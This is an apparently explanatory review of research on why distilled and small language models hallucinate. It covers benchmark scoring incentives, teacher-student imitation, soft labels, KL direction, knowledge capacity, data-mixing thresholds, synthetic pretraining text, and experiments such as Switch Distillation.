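Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but most benchmarks discourage it. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, "I don't know" is never the best reply, because any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

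Under the penalised scoring that Wei and colleagues suggest, an answer with a probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · k

which beats the zero for abstaining when p > k / (1 + k). To make answering pay only above a confidence of t, a benchmark should therefore set the penalty at t / (1 − t). This is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 3 for 75%. (The paper lists 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.) For a blind guess at a birthday, any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes abstaining the better choice. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the threshold in each question's instructions, so that one model can adapt to all of them.

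Whether a model should answer or abstain depends on p, its chance of answering correctly, so the right decision can differ between teacher and student. If the teacher has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly and the student has a 30% chance, then at a threshold of 75% the teacher should answer and the student should abstain. Without a penalty for wrong answers, both should answer, so a developer who selects students by accuracy alone has no reason to prefer one that abstains.

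This argument establishes what the scoring rewards, but not how much hallucination results. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but do not separate them empirically. The incentive is indirect when developers use benchmarks only to choose between model versions, and more direct in RLVR if the reward is itself a right-or-wrong score.

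### Imitating a better-informed teacher

Imitation can teach a model to guess even if its answers are never scored. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023 (on the 19th, according to Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). Leo Gao had already stated its core in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a post that was online by 11 December 2021. The idea may be older still, since a comment below the post points to related work by Ortega and colleagues from the same year.

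Gao considers a model that imitates a person who knows more than it does. Let h be a fact that the person knows and the model does not. The model's best imitation averages the person's behaviour over the possible values of h:

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) · P(h)

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to guessing a value for h and then behaving as if the guess were known. If the person stated a birthday plainly because they knew it, the model will state its guess just as plainly.

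In a hypothetical example, a teacher model has learned the birthdays of 900 out of 1,000 people and answers "I don't know" for the other 100. Its student learned 300 of those 900 birthdays during pretraining and can distinguish them from the ones it hasn't learned. The student trains on the teacher's answers about other people, in the same proportions, and is then tested on the original 1,000.

Among people whose birthdays the student has not learned, the teacher gave a date for six out of seven and abstained for the seventh. Suppose the student cannot tell which people the teacher had not learned about either. If it gives "I don't know" a probability q and spreads the rest evenly over 365 dates, its average loss on these questions is

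−(1/7) · log q − (6/7) · log[(1 − q) / 365]

This is lowest at q = 1/7. The student will therefore decline to give about 100 of the 700 birthdays it has not learned and make up about 600, one or two of which will be right by luck.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| Student imitating the teacher | 302 | **598** | 100 |
| Student trained to match its own knowledge | 300 | **0** | 700 |

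The imitating student has the lowest loss it can achieve, yet it makes 598 false statements where its teacher made none. It has learned how often the teacher abstains instead of when the student should abstain, given its own knowledge.

According to The Decoder, Schulman applied the argument to small models trained on ChatGPT's output, such as Alpaca, and predicted that they would hallucinate more. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explained how the argument applies to distillation and also described the opposite error, in which a student learns to decline questions that it could answer but its teacher could not. This error should be rarer when the student knows less than the teacher, though it can still happen if the two were trained on different text.

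Commenters on the post raised two objections. The first was that fine-tuning all of a model's weights might teach it the missing fact, as pretraining would. Goldberg had allowed for this, arguing that memorising a single answer does no harm but doesn't help with other questions, and training is supposed to generalise to those. The second was that in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early assistant, models hallucinated less after SFT than before it, and less than models that had also gone through reinforcement learning. Another commenter replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters. These results are a reason to doubt that SFT always increases hallucination, but they do not test a small student with a much larger teacher.

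The birthday example also assumes that the student has no clues about what the teacher doesn't know. If the teacher mostly declined to answer questions about obscure people, the student could learn to do the same and would make fewer false statements than the table shows. Later experiments test this argument.

Gao and Goldberg both suggest reinforcement learning as a remedy, because it scores the model's own answers. Goldberg suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a lower one for abstaining and a strong penalty for a wrong answer, which again creates a confidence threshold. But reinforcement learning can't reward abstaining if the model never says "I don't know", so the model may first need some supervised examples of it.

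### What soft labels change

A teacher's soft label for one fact can also carry information about other facts. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained teachers to memorise random pairs of inputs and labels. They then trained students on the teacher's soft labels for some of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Because the pairs followed no pattern, a student trained only on ordinary labels could do no better than chance.

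The simplest version uses a linear model with two possible labels, and the student is trained on the teacher's raw scores. Such a teacher can memorise up to about twice as many random labels as it has weights. Suppose it has 1,000 weights and has memorised 1,800 labels. Each score gives one linear equation in the teacher's weights, so a student trained on 60% of the examples has 1,080 equations for 1,000 unknowns. It can solve for every weight and recover the other 720 labels.

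The effect was weaker in a language model, but still large. A GPT-2 teacher memorised labels for 6,000 sequences of random numbers. Students with the same architecture were trained on 20%, 50% or 80% of the sequences, and they correctly labelled 21%, 52% and 65% of the remainder, respectively, compared with 0.1% by chance. Counting the facts in a student's training text can therefore underestimate what the student can learn.

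Much of this information lies in the small probabilities that the teacher gives to unlikely answers. Developers can make these probabilities larger by raising the temperature, a number that divides the logits before they are converted into probabilities. At a temperature near zero, soft labels become hard labels and the extra information disappears. Setting the smallest probabilities to zero also hurt the students' results, so Behrens and Zdeborová suspect that the common practice of keeping only the teacher's top few probabilities could prevent memorised facts from reaching the student.

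Their main experiments use students as large as the teachers, and they caution that the results may not carry over to deeper networks or natural data. A student too small to represent the teacher's function cannot copy it exactly, however many soft labels it is trained on.

Soft labels also don't clearly show a student when to abstain. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) explains that a model's probabilities do not distinguish a question with many valid answers from one the model knows too little about. A teacher might spread its probability widely both when asked to name any French city and when asked for a birthday it never learned, but the student should learn to abstain only in the second case.

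When the teacher has learned a fact that the student cannot store, the direction of the KL divergence matters a lot. Suppose that, for each person, the teacher assigns 98.9% probability to the right birthday, 1% to "I don't know" and 0.1% to all the wrong dates together. The student has learned none of the birthdays, so it must use the same distribution for everyone. Forward KL is lowest when that distribution is the arithmetic mean of the teacher's distributions, so the student outputs "I don't know" 1% of the time and a made-up date the other 99%.

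Reverse KL is lowest at the rescaled geometric average. Any given date is wrong for nearly everyone, so its geometric average is tiny, and the student says "I don't know" about 91% of the time. This is an inference from the two formulas, not an experimental result, and it depends on very small probabilities. If the teacher gave "I don't know" a probability of only 0.01%, the student would say it about 9% of the time.

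### Precision at the expense of coverage

Distillation can also narrow the range of a student's outputs. In *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, Cha and Cho (2025) first show this with points in eight separate clusters and a student that can form only one cluster. A student trained directly on the points places its cluster in the middle, where there are no points. The teacher, which has four clusters, can sharpen its output until nearly all of it comes from one of them, and a student trained on that output covers a small region well and misses the rest. This happens even under forward KL, because the teacher's sharpened output already leaves out most of the data.

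They then repeated the test with language models from the SmolLM2 family. A model with 1.7 billion parameters stood in for the real world and generated 10 million passages. They trained a teacher with 360 million parameters on these passages, and students with 135 million parameters on text the teacher generated at various temperatures. Precision is the average log-probability that the 1.7B model assigns to the student's text. Coverage, which the paper calls recall, is the average log-probability that the student assigns to the 1.7B model's text. Values closer to zero are better.

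| Source of the student's training text | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher at temperature 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |
| Teacher at temperature 1.0 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
| 1.7B model directly, no teacher | −5.60 | −4.01 |

Lowering the temperature greatly improved precision and slightly reduced coverage. However, precision here means plausibility to a larger model, so a popular misconception could score well. All the passages began from the single word "The". Cha and Cho leave open whether the trade-off holds in post-training.

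If it does extend to facts, the effect on hallucination should depend on who chooses the subject. A student that writes freely can keep to common facts it has learned well. When a user asks about an obscure person, the student's narrower coverage is a disadvantage unless it has learned to abstain.

### Whether a student inherits its teacher's error floor

Kalai and Vempala prove their bound for any algorithm that turns training text into a language model. Training a teacher on the text and then a student on the teacher is one such algorithm, provided that the student has no other source of facts. Under the same assumptions, then,

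student's hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share in the teacher's data − student's miscalibration − small corrections

Soft labels should not lower the minimum hallucination rate, because they can only pass on what the teacher learned from the same text. This is a short inference from the paper, which does not discuss distillation.

The miscalibration in this formula is relative to the original text, not to the teacher. A student that copies its teacher's distribution exactly will hallucinate as often as the teacher. But a student that is only calibrated to its teacher may be miscalibrated to the original text by as much as the teacher's distribution differs from it, and the guarantee weakens accordingly. A student can therefore fall below the floor, for instance by training on low-temperature text or by learning to abstain more often than its teacher, but both make it a worse predictor of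 the original text.

A student can also do worse than its teacher, because the teacher's text is limited and contains errors. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in that text concern birthdays that appear only once, and 10% of the repeated statements are false. A student calibrated to this text would make up about 20% of its birthday statements and copy errors in 10% of the other 80%, so about 28% would be wrong. More text from the teacher would reduce the made-up share, but the student would still copy any false date that the teacher consistently repeats.

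## Experiments on model size and pretraining data

To isolate the effects of size and data, researchers need to know which facts a model saw in training and how often. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that it is hard to estimate how often a given fact appears in a modern corpus, even with full access to the data. Many researchers therefore invent facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and choose how many times the model will see them.

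Most of the models in these experiments learned by next-token prediction without a teacher. The experiments show what a student-sized model can learn from text, but not what a teacher's probabilities would add.

### How many facts fit in a small model

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. A program randomly assigned each person a gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, then stated these facts in varied English sentences. Because the facts were chosen at random, the amount of information in them can be calculated. There are 2 genders, 67,200 dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, so each person's facts contain about 47.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the product of these numbers.

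In "Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3," Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch and used each model's loss on names and attributes to calculate how many bits it must have stored. When models saw each fact 1,000 times in training, storage peaked at about 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. At 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit. Compressing the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced capacity, but compressing them to 4 cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter, so a student compressed that far to fit on a phone can store much less knowledge.

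Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity with random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They subtracted from the total the number of bits still needed to encode the strings with the model's help, and increased the dataset until the difference stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to another family of small models and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. The number of bits per parameter depends on the set-up, but capacity grew roughly in proportion to model size in all three experiments.

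The biography results give the following estimates for a student with 1 billion parameters. These estimates extrapolate from models half that size or smaller and leave out the bits needed for names.

| Training condition | Bits per parameter | Biographies stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, biographies only | 2 | 42 million |
| The same, then compressed to 4-bit weights | 0.7 | 15 million |
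| 100 exposures, biographies only | 1 | 21 million |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths of the text is junk | 0.05 | **1 million** |

Whether 2 billion bits is a lot depends on what the student is supposed to know. Allen-Zhu and Li guess that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. If so, the student could hold at least a seventh of it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Lu and colleagues' much more demanding estimate that memorising every fact in the Wikidata database would take about 1,000 billion parameters.

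The last row of the table is probably closest to real pretraining. Its junk biographies were drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared. This junk cut the capacity for useful facts 20-fold, even though the model still saw each useful fact 100 times. Raising that to 300 times reduced the loss to 3-fold. Junk that repeated facts about the same 1,000 people did no damage, so the problem is other rare facts, not the volume of text. Putting a special marker in front of every useful biography reduced the loss from 20-fold to 2-fold, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a domain name such as wikipedia.org could have the same effect.

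### Thresholds when facts are mixed with web text

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) replaced the artificial junk with real web pages. They mixed biographies of 320,000 fictional people into the web text and trained models of 14 to 410 million parameters. They counted a fact as memorised if the model completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right words.

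With a fixed mixture, recall stayed near zero as the models got larger, then jumped above 60% once they passed a certain size. Increasing the share of biographies while keeping model size fixed produced a similar jump. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of its training text and began to improve steadily only above 30%.

Longer training barely helped below the threshold. With biographies making up 20% of the training data, Gu and colleagues extended the 70-million-parameter run to 512 billion tokens. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but recall was still near zero. By a simple estimate, the model had enough capacity for the biographies, which contain roughly 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, it could have held 140 million.

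Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and training spends it wherever it lowers the loss most. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as C + A · M^(−α), one more unit of capacity spent on web text lowers that loss by

α · A · M^(−α−1)

Spending the same unit on a fact lowers the loss in proportion to how often the fact appears. In a small model the web text always offers the better return, so the fact is never worth storing. A larger model has already captured the easy patterns in web text, and rarer facts become worthwhile. The minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact should therefore scale as

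threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues tested this with biographies of varying frequency. They estimated α at 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, and measured an exponent of 1.152. At the measured exponent, a fact must make up about 14 times as large a share of the training text for a model a tenth of the size to learn it. A 1-billion-parameter student would need about 54 times the share a 32-billion-parameter teacher needs, if the relationship holds over that range.

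Many facts should therefore lie above the teacher's threshold but below the student's, which is a reason to expect the mismatch that Gao's and Schulman's argument relies on.

The theory also suggests two remedies that make individual facts more frequent without adding more factual text overall. The first is to remove some of the facts. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none of 1.28 million biographies, but when Gu and colleagues deleted a random half of them, it recalled 37% of the original set. When they kept 62.5%, recall was again near zero. The second is to add compact versions of the facts, such as a line with only a name, birth date and occupation. In continued training on real Wikipedia biographies, adding compact lines equal to 30% of the original tokens increased the number of learned facts about 20-fold. A teacher that rewrites documents as dense lists of facts could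 help a small student in the same way.

### Repetition and hallucination on a knowledge graph

An earlier experiment used real facts and counted hallucinations directly. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) took triples of subject, relation and object from a Google database, such as an album, "has track" and a song title. They trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters only on these triples. A model hallucinated if, given a subject and relation, it produced an object that the training data did not list for them.

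For a fixed set of facts, larger models and longer training generally produced fewer hallucinations. Adding more facts produced more hallucinations, even though additional data usually helps. Each triple appeared only once per pass and few could be inferred from others, so a larger dataset meant more to memorise.

Models needed at least 20 passes over the data to get close to the lowest hallucination rate for their size. On the smallest dataset, the largest and longest-trained model still hallucinated on about 5% of the facts it had seen. Always choosing the most probable token lowered this to about 1.5%, but the model then gave fewer of the correct answers to questions that had several. Hron and colleagues conclude that keeping hallucination at or below 5% requires a model about ten times larger than the size usually considered optimal for that amount of data.

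Every model had a hallucination rate of at least 50% on unseen facts, and training beyond about 20 passes over the data tended to raise it. However, the models had no way to decline to answer, so the rate reflects missing knowledge as much as a tendency to invent. One advantage of small students is that a separately trained detector could pick out their remaining hallucinations more easily than those of larger models.

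### The plateau before recall

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed a model with 44 million parameters (not counting embeddings) as it learned fictional biographies, and found three phases:

- The model quickly learns the overall statistics, such as which birthplaces are common.
- Its loss then stays flat, at the level of an ideal model that knows those statistics and nothing about any individual.
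- Finally, it starts to link individuals to their own attributes.

The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people. During the plateau, the model develops the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the place where it predicts the attribute. Zucchet and colleagues checked this by saving a model's attention patterns at different stages and imposing them on a new model as it trained. A new model given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau itself.

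Mentioning some people more often than others shortens the plateau, because a model can develop these patterns on a few frequently mentioned people and then reuse them for everyone else. After the plateau, however, the model takes longer to learn about the rarely mentioned people. The distribution that best balanced these effects was more uneven when training was short or the population was large. A schedule that began with a subset of people and then switched to all of them equally worked even better.

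During the plateau, the model's predictions about people it had never seen matched the overall statistics, as they should when a model has no information about a person. Once it began to recall the people in its training data, it also became overconfident, predicting specific, wrong attributes for unseen people. These models therefore hallucinated more than the once-seen-fact bound requires, since that bound describes a calibrated model. They were still less confident about unseen people than about people they had seen, and post-training could in principle use that difference to teach abstention.

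Zucchet and colleagues suggest putting synthetic data early in pretraining, since a model keeps little of what it sees before the plateau ends. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) later tested four kinds of synthetic or structured data, including reference text and code, as a separate first stage. At equal compute, none beat training on natural language throughout, and the models forgot what they had learned in the first stage. The study did not use biographies or measure hallucination, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for factual recall.

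### When a falsehood is more likely than the truth

Artificial biographies omit much of what makes natural text difficult. A program assigns the attributes independently, so a name does not help predict a birthplace, and sources never disagree. The facts also share one format and are about equally hard to learn. Gu and colleagues expect different kinds of real facts to have different thresholds, which would turn a sudden jump into a gradual rise. They found a similar relationship in released models, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency, but the slope varied between model families.

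Independent attributes also rule out a common source of hallucination, in which a popular fact displaces a rare one. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv et al., 2026) gives the example of a corpus that mentions Brand A's red shoes 1,000 times as often as Brand B's blue ones. A model can lower its loss almost as far as possible by learning that "red" follows "shoes are", whatever the brand. It then gives "red" a higher probability than "blue" for Brand B's shoes.

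*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested the effect of frequency by continuing to train models on 50 pairs of fictional people. Each prompt described both members of a pair almost identically and mentioned an institution. When the two people had equal exposure to their institutions, the models had almost no preference. Making the exposure unequal shifted the preference towards the person whom training had linked more often with the institution in the prompt. Only the exposure schedule changed between runs, so this is good evidence that exposure caused the shift.

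*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that this kind of hallucination increases with the logarithm of both model size and the popular fact's relative frequency. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) found that larger models show the problem earlier in training but recover from it sooner. A comparison at a single point in training could therefore make either the larger or the smaller model look worse.

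Liu and colleagues propose lowering the probability of false answers while raising that of true ones. They take a base model's most likely answers to a factual prompt, keep the wrong ones, and apply DPO with the true answer as preferred and a wrong one as rejected. At the same time, they train the model on the true statement with ordinary next-token prediction. They start from existing Qwen3 and Llama3 base models, so despite its name, the method is continued training, not pretraining from scratch.

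On PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, Qwen3-4B started at 13% accuracy. A correct answer was among its most likely candidates for 32% of the questions, which fits the idea that the model often ranks false answers above correct ones it has partly learned. Next-token training alone raised accuracy to 30%, DPO alone lowered it to 10%, and combining the two raised it to 38%. With Llama3-8B, the combined method raised accuracy from 24% to 50%, but next-token training alone lowered it to 13%. That drop is odd and makes the 50% harder to interpret.

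These gains show that the method can teach a model particular facts, but not that the model makes up less when it doesn't know a fact. Liu and colleagues think answering "I don't know" hides the problem, and they don't report how often the model abstains.

### Pretraining text written by a teacher

Pretraining a student on teacher-written text is a form of sequence-level distillation. The simplest test is a variant of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment in which Meta's LLaMA2 wrote 40 versions of each biography. The peak capacity was still about 2 bits per parameter, though slightly lower, because LLaMA2 added irrelevant details that differed between versions. Such invented details thus seem to use up some of a student's capacity without preventing it from learning the consistent facts.

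The teacher model also affects which facts appear in the student's training data. When it rewrites a whole passage, it tends to keep the main events and drop minor names, table entries and exact dates. To keep more of these details, *AFCS* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to extract individual facts from Wikipedia, then write text around each one. The resulting text contained 85% of a sample of facts from the source articles, compared with 73% for WRAP and 77% for Nemotron-CC, which both rewrite passages.

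They continued the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B on 20 billion tokens of each kind of text. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose from 3.6% to 5.6% with the fact-based text and to 4.0% with either of the others. The last gain is within the margin of error. PopQA shows where the facts came in:

| Monthly page views of the subject | Before | WRAP | Fact-based text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 25.1% | 32.5% | **38.2%** |
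| 100 to 1,000 | 11.6% | 14.7% | **20.6%** |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 19.6% | 22.0% | **26.1%** |
| Over 10,000 | 50.6% | 48.7% | 49.9% |

The gains are in rarer facts, as expected from the exposure experiments. Covering more facts and asking several questions about each both seem to help. With question-and-answer text only, PopQA accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.7% when each fact had a single question, and to 24.8% when the text covered half as many facts. A 32-billion-parameter model also improved, although it was larger than its teacher. This was possible because the facts came from Wikipedia and the teacher supplied only the wording. Wang and colleagues measured only correct answers, so the effect on hallucination is unknown.

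*It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs and several universities, examines what models do when they lack a fact. The researchers trained small models from scratch entirely on synthetic text, most of it grounded in 58,698 Wikipedia articles. In a fifth of the factual examples, the target response was a refusal, a correction or a hedge, so that the model would not learn to answer every question.

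They asked each model about 500 subjects from those articles and checked its claims against the source. Of the claims that the article either supported or contradicted, 43% were supported for a model with 56 million parameters, 65% for one with 321 million and 79% for one with 594 million. The smallest model was trained on more tokens than the largest of the three, so a shortage of data doesn't explain its errors, though the models differed in shape as well as size. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B scored 66%, but the test favours models trained on text about these subjects.

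A fourth model had 13 billion parameters and used about 1 billion per token. It abstained on 20% of the subjects from its training articles and on 67% of 600 subjects from outside them. When it answered, the supported share of its claims was 82% for subjects from the articles and 62% for outside subjects. OLMoE, a web-trained model that also uses about 1 billion parameters per token, abstained on 7% of the outside subjects, and 81% of its claims about them were supported, presumably because web text had covered many of these subjects. The synthetic-text model therefore knew less about the outside subjects and usually declined to answer, but it still made many false claims when it did answer.

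The model declined to answer more often on subjects it hadn't studied, even though the refusal examples used absurd, ambiguous or otherwise unanswerable questions rather than facts selected because the student lacked them. This is encouraging evidence that teacher-written pretraining text can teach abstention. However, the researchers did not train a version without the refusal examples, so it is uncertain how much those examples contributed.

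The training text also included reasoning with symbols for certainty and uncertainty. In the three larger models, answers whose reasoning contained mostly uncertainty symbols had a lower share of supported claims, for example 25% compared with 35% in the 321-million-parameter model. In the 56-million-parameter model, the share was 17% either way. This model had learned to write the symbols and made slightly fewer claims when it used the uncertain ones, but its choice of symbols was unrelated to whether those claims were true.

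## Experiments on distilling during pretraining and mid-training

Training on teacher-generated text changes both the facts in the student's data and their wording. Logit distillation on existing text changes only what the student learns from each token, so it can isolate the effect of the teacher's probabilities. He et al. tested logit distillation at two stages of training and found opposite effects on factual recall.

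### One method at two stages

He and colleagues trained copies of OLMo 2 1B under two conditions. For pretraining, the student started from random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. For mid-training, it started from Ai2's checkpoint, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and continued for another 60 billion. Both conditions used Ai2's mid-training mixture. The teachers were the post-trained Instruct versions of OLMo 2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each teacher, they varied α, the weight on imitation, and tried both directions of KL divergence.

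In pretraining, moderate forward-KL distillation tended to improve both reasoning and factual recall over next-token prediction, regardless of the teacher. Recall began to decline when α was high, especially under reverse KL. In mid-training, reasoning still rose with α, but no setting beat next-token prediction on recall.

The table shows average scores after mid-training with the 7B teacher and α = 0.5. Factual recall is the average score on TriviaQA, SimpleQA and Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google). Switch Distillation is a method that He and colleagues designed in response to these results.

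| | Reasoning | Factual recall | Multiple-choice knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 10.5 | 27.2 | 27.5 |
| Next-token prediction | 26.1 | **30.3** | 41.3 |
| Forward KL | 36.1 | 29.0 | 47.0 |
| Reverse KL | 38.8 | 28.5 | 47.7 |
| Switch Distillation | **44.7** | 29.3 | **49.3** |

Overall recall rose by 3.1 points under next-token prediction and by 1.8 points under forward KL, so distillation slowed the learning of facts by about two-fifths. Most of the gap came from TriviaQA, where next-token prediction scored 56.7% and forward KL 53.9%. On SimpleQA the scores were 8.7% and 8.4%, a difference well within the margin of error.

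Multiple-choice scores, by contrast, improved. In tests such as MMLU, the model only has to recognise the right answer among listed options, which is easier than producing it, as the model must to answer a user's open question correctly. A developer who tracked knowledge only through such tests would conclude that distillation had improved it.

He and colleagues report how many answers were right, but not how many of the others were wrong answers and how many were abstentions, so none of these scores is a hallucination rate. After mid-training, the students were still base models and were prompted with solved examples, so they probably abstained very little, and lower recall probably meant more wrong answers. During post-training, a model can learn to decline to answer, so the same drop in recall afterward could come with either more or less hallucination.

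Because both stages used the same data mixture, He and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the student had already learned. That is plausible, but the stages also differed in length, and the peak learning rate was about five times lower in mid-training. A run that varied only the starting checkpoint would show whether their explanation is right. Distillation also helped recall in pretraining and hurt it in mid-training with a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 student and a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, though the curves were noisier than with OLMo 2.

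### Why the remaining facts get weak supervision

He and colleagues start their explanation with the teacher's confidence, which varies with the type of text. They measured teacher entropy at about 107,000 positions in 240 documents. The teacher had lower entropy on a random token from mathematics or instruction data than on one from the other sources in 74% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the teacher's size and stage of training. For four models from other families, the range was 70% to 77%. In every type of text, the teacher's top prediction matched the real next token more often when its entropy was low.

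To study the order in which a student learns facts, He and colleagues sorted the recall questions into fifths by the 7B teacher's entropy at the first token of the answer. By the end of pretraining, OLMo 2 1B, trained without a teacher, ranked a correct first token highest for 67% of the questions in the lowest-entropy fifth and 5% in the highest. The facts left to learn in mid-training are therefore mostly ones on which the teacher is uncertain. Entropy may partly reflect how often a fact appears on the web, since rare facts are hard for both teacher and student.

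Finally, an unsure teacher weakens the training signal. Training changes the student's raw score for the correct token in proportion to the gradient. If the student gives that token a probability S and the teacher gives it T, the upward push is

cross-entropy: 1 − S

forward KL: T − S

Cross-entropy keeps raising the student's probability for the target token toward 1, whereas forward KL stops changing the student once it matches the teacher. The table shows invented cases, in which the even mix uses α = 0.5 and all probabilities are computed at a temperature of 1.

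| Teacher T | Student S | Cross-entropy | Forward KL | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | **0.95** | **0.25** | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.15 |

When the teacher is confident, the two losses are almost interchangeable. When the teacher gives the right answer a probability of only 0.30, forward KL pushes the student toward that answer about a quarter as strongly as next-token prediction does. In the last row, the student already gives the right answer a higher probability than the teacher does, and forward KL lowers it. He and colleagues used a temperature of 2 in their experiments, which changes the exact values. They found that the even mix pushed about half as strongly as next-token prediction on the highest-entropy facts.

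The same formula applies to wrong answers, which matter more for hallucination. Suppose the teacher gives a wrong name a probability of 0.20 and the student gives it 0.05. Cross-entropy pushes the name down by 0.05, while forward KL pushes it up by 0.15, even though the training text contains the right name. The student learns the teacher's plausible mistakes along with its knowledge. It also learns to spread its probability, which could make it less overconfident. He and colleagues' scores cannot show which effect is larger.

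Keeping only the teacher's top few hundred probabilities can make this worse. Yuan, Li and Xu (2026) show in *Let the Data Decide* that when the true token is not among them, its target becomes zero. A student that gave the token a probability of 0.05 then gets a training signal of −0.05 for it, instead of the +0.95 it would get if the target were one. This is more likely to happen to a rare surname than to a common word. For Gemma 3, Google instead sampled 256 tokens at each position according to the teacher's probabilities, which gives unlikely tokens some chance of being included.

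The recall results at different entropy levels fit the explanation. After pretraining, forward KL beat next-token prediction on the two fifths of facts with the lowest entropy, and the advantage disappeared as entropy rose. After mid-training, the largest deficits were on the high-entropy facts. This evidence is correlational because the experiments did not vary the teacher's confidence on particular facts while holding everything else fixed.

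### Switch Distillation

If the teacher helps mainly where it is confident, a developer can distill only on those tokens. For each batch, Switch Distillation ranks the tokens by teacher entropy and applies reverse KL to the lowest 20% and standard cross-entropy to the rest. It averages the loss within each group and adds the two averages. Since the distilled group is a quarter the size of the other, each of its tokens has four times the weight of a token in the other group, before scaling for temperature.

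Compared with next-token prediction, the method with the 7B teacher raised the reasoning average by 71% and lowered recall by 1 point.

| Variant, 7B teacher | Reasoning | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 26.1 | 30.3 |
| Switch Distillation | **44.7** | 29.3 |
| Equal weight for every token | 39.3 | about 30.3 |
| Teacher's top prediction as a hard label | 38.3 | **30.6** |
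| Distil a random 20% of tokens | 38.2 | 28.5 |
| Distil where the top prediction is correct | 40.3 | 24.2 |

Two of the variants look better than the main method for a developer who cares most about facts. Giving every token equal weight matched next-token prediction on recall and kept most of the improvement in reasoning. Replacing the soft labels with the teacher's top prediction gave the highest recall and kept about two-thirds of the reasoning improvement. When the teacher is confident, its top prediction usually matches the text, so this second variant is close to next-token prediction with extra weight on easily predicted tokens. Its reasoning result suggests that much of the improvement comes from the weighting rather than the soft labels.

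In the last row, recall ended 3 points below its level before mid-training, even though distilling only where the teacher's top prediction was correct should have been safe. The weak-supervision account does not obviously predict this drop, so it is probably incomplete.

### Recall through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

He and colleagues then put each model through OLMo 2 1B's post-training stages, without further distillation. Average factual recall changed as follows.

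| After | Next-token prediction | Forward KL, 7B teacher | Switch, 7B teacher | Switch, 13B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | **30.3** | 29.0 | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| SFT | 28.7 | 28.5 | **29.4** | 29.2 |
| DPO | 28.2 | 28.3 | 28.8 | **28.9** |
| First RLVR round | 28.1 | 28.1 | 28.4 | **28.8** |
| Second RLVR round | 27.5 | 27.4 | 28.2 | **28.9** |

The deficit from distillation disappears, mainly because the model trained without a teacher loses more. With the 7B teacher, the ranking changes only during SFT, after which the next-token and Switch models each lose about 1.2 points. The Switch model stays well ahead on reasoning, at 50.6 compared with 38.5 for the next-token model.

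During SFT, the next-token model's score fell from 25.5% to 21.7% on Natural Questions but by only 0.4 points on TriviaQA. General forgetting should have affected both tests, so part of the drop on Natural Questions may reflect a change in how the model words its answers. The Switch model's score on Natural Questions barely changed, from 24.6% to 24.5%, possibly because its teacher had already been post-trained and SFT therefore required a smaller change in style.

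The final lead in recall is small. After SFT, the 7B-teacher Switch model's lead over the strongest rival method on Natural Questions was statistically significant, but after the last round none of the recall leads was. He et al. also lowered the learning rate for SFT because they found factual forgetting was worst at that stage. The standard rate would probably cause more forgetting and might also change the gap between methods.

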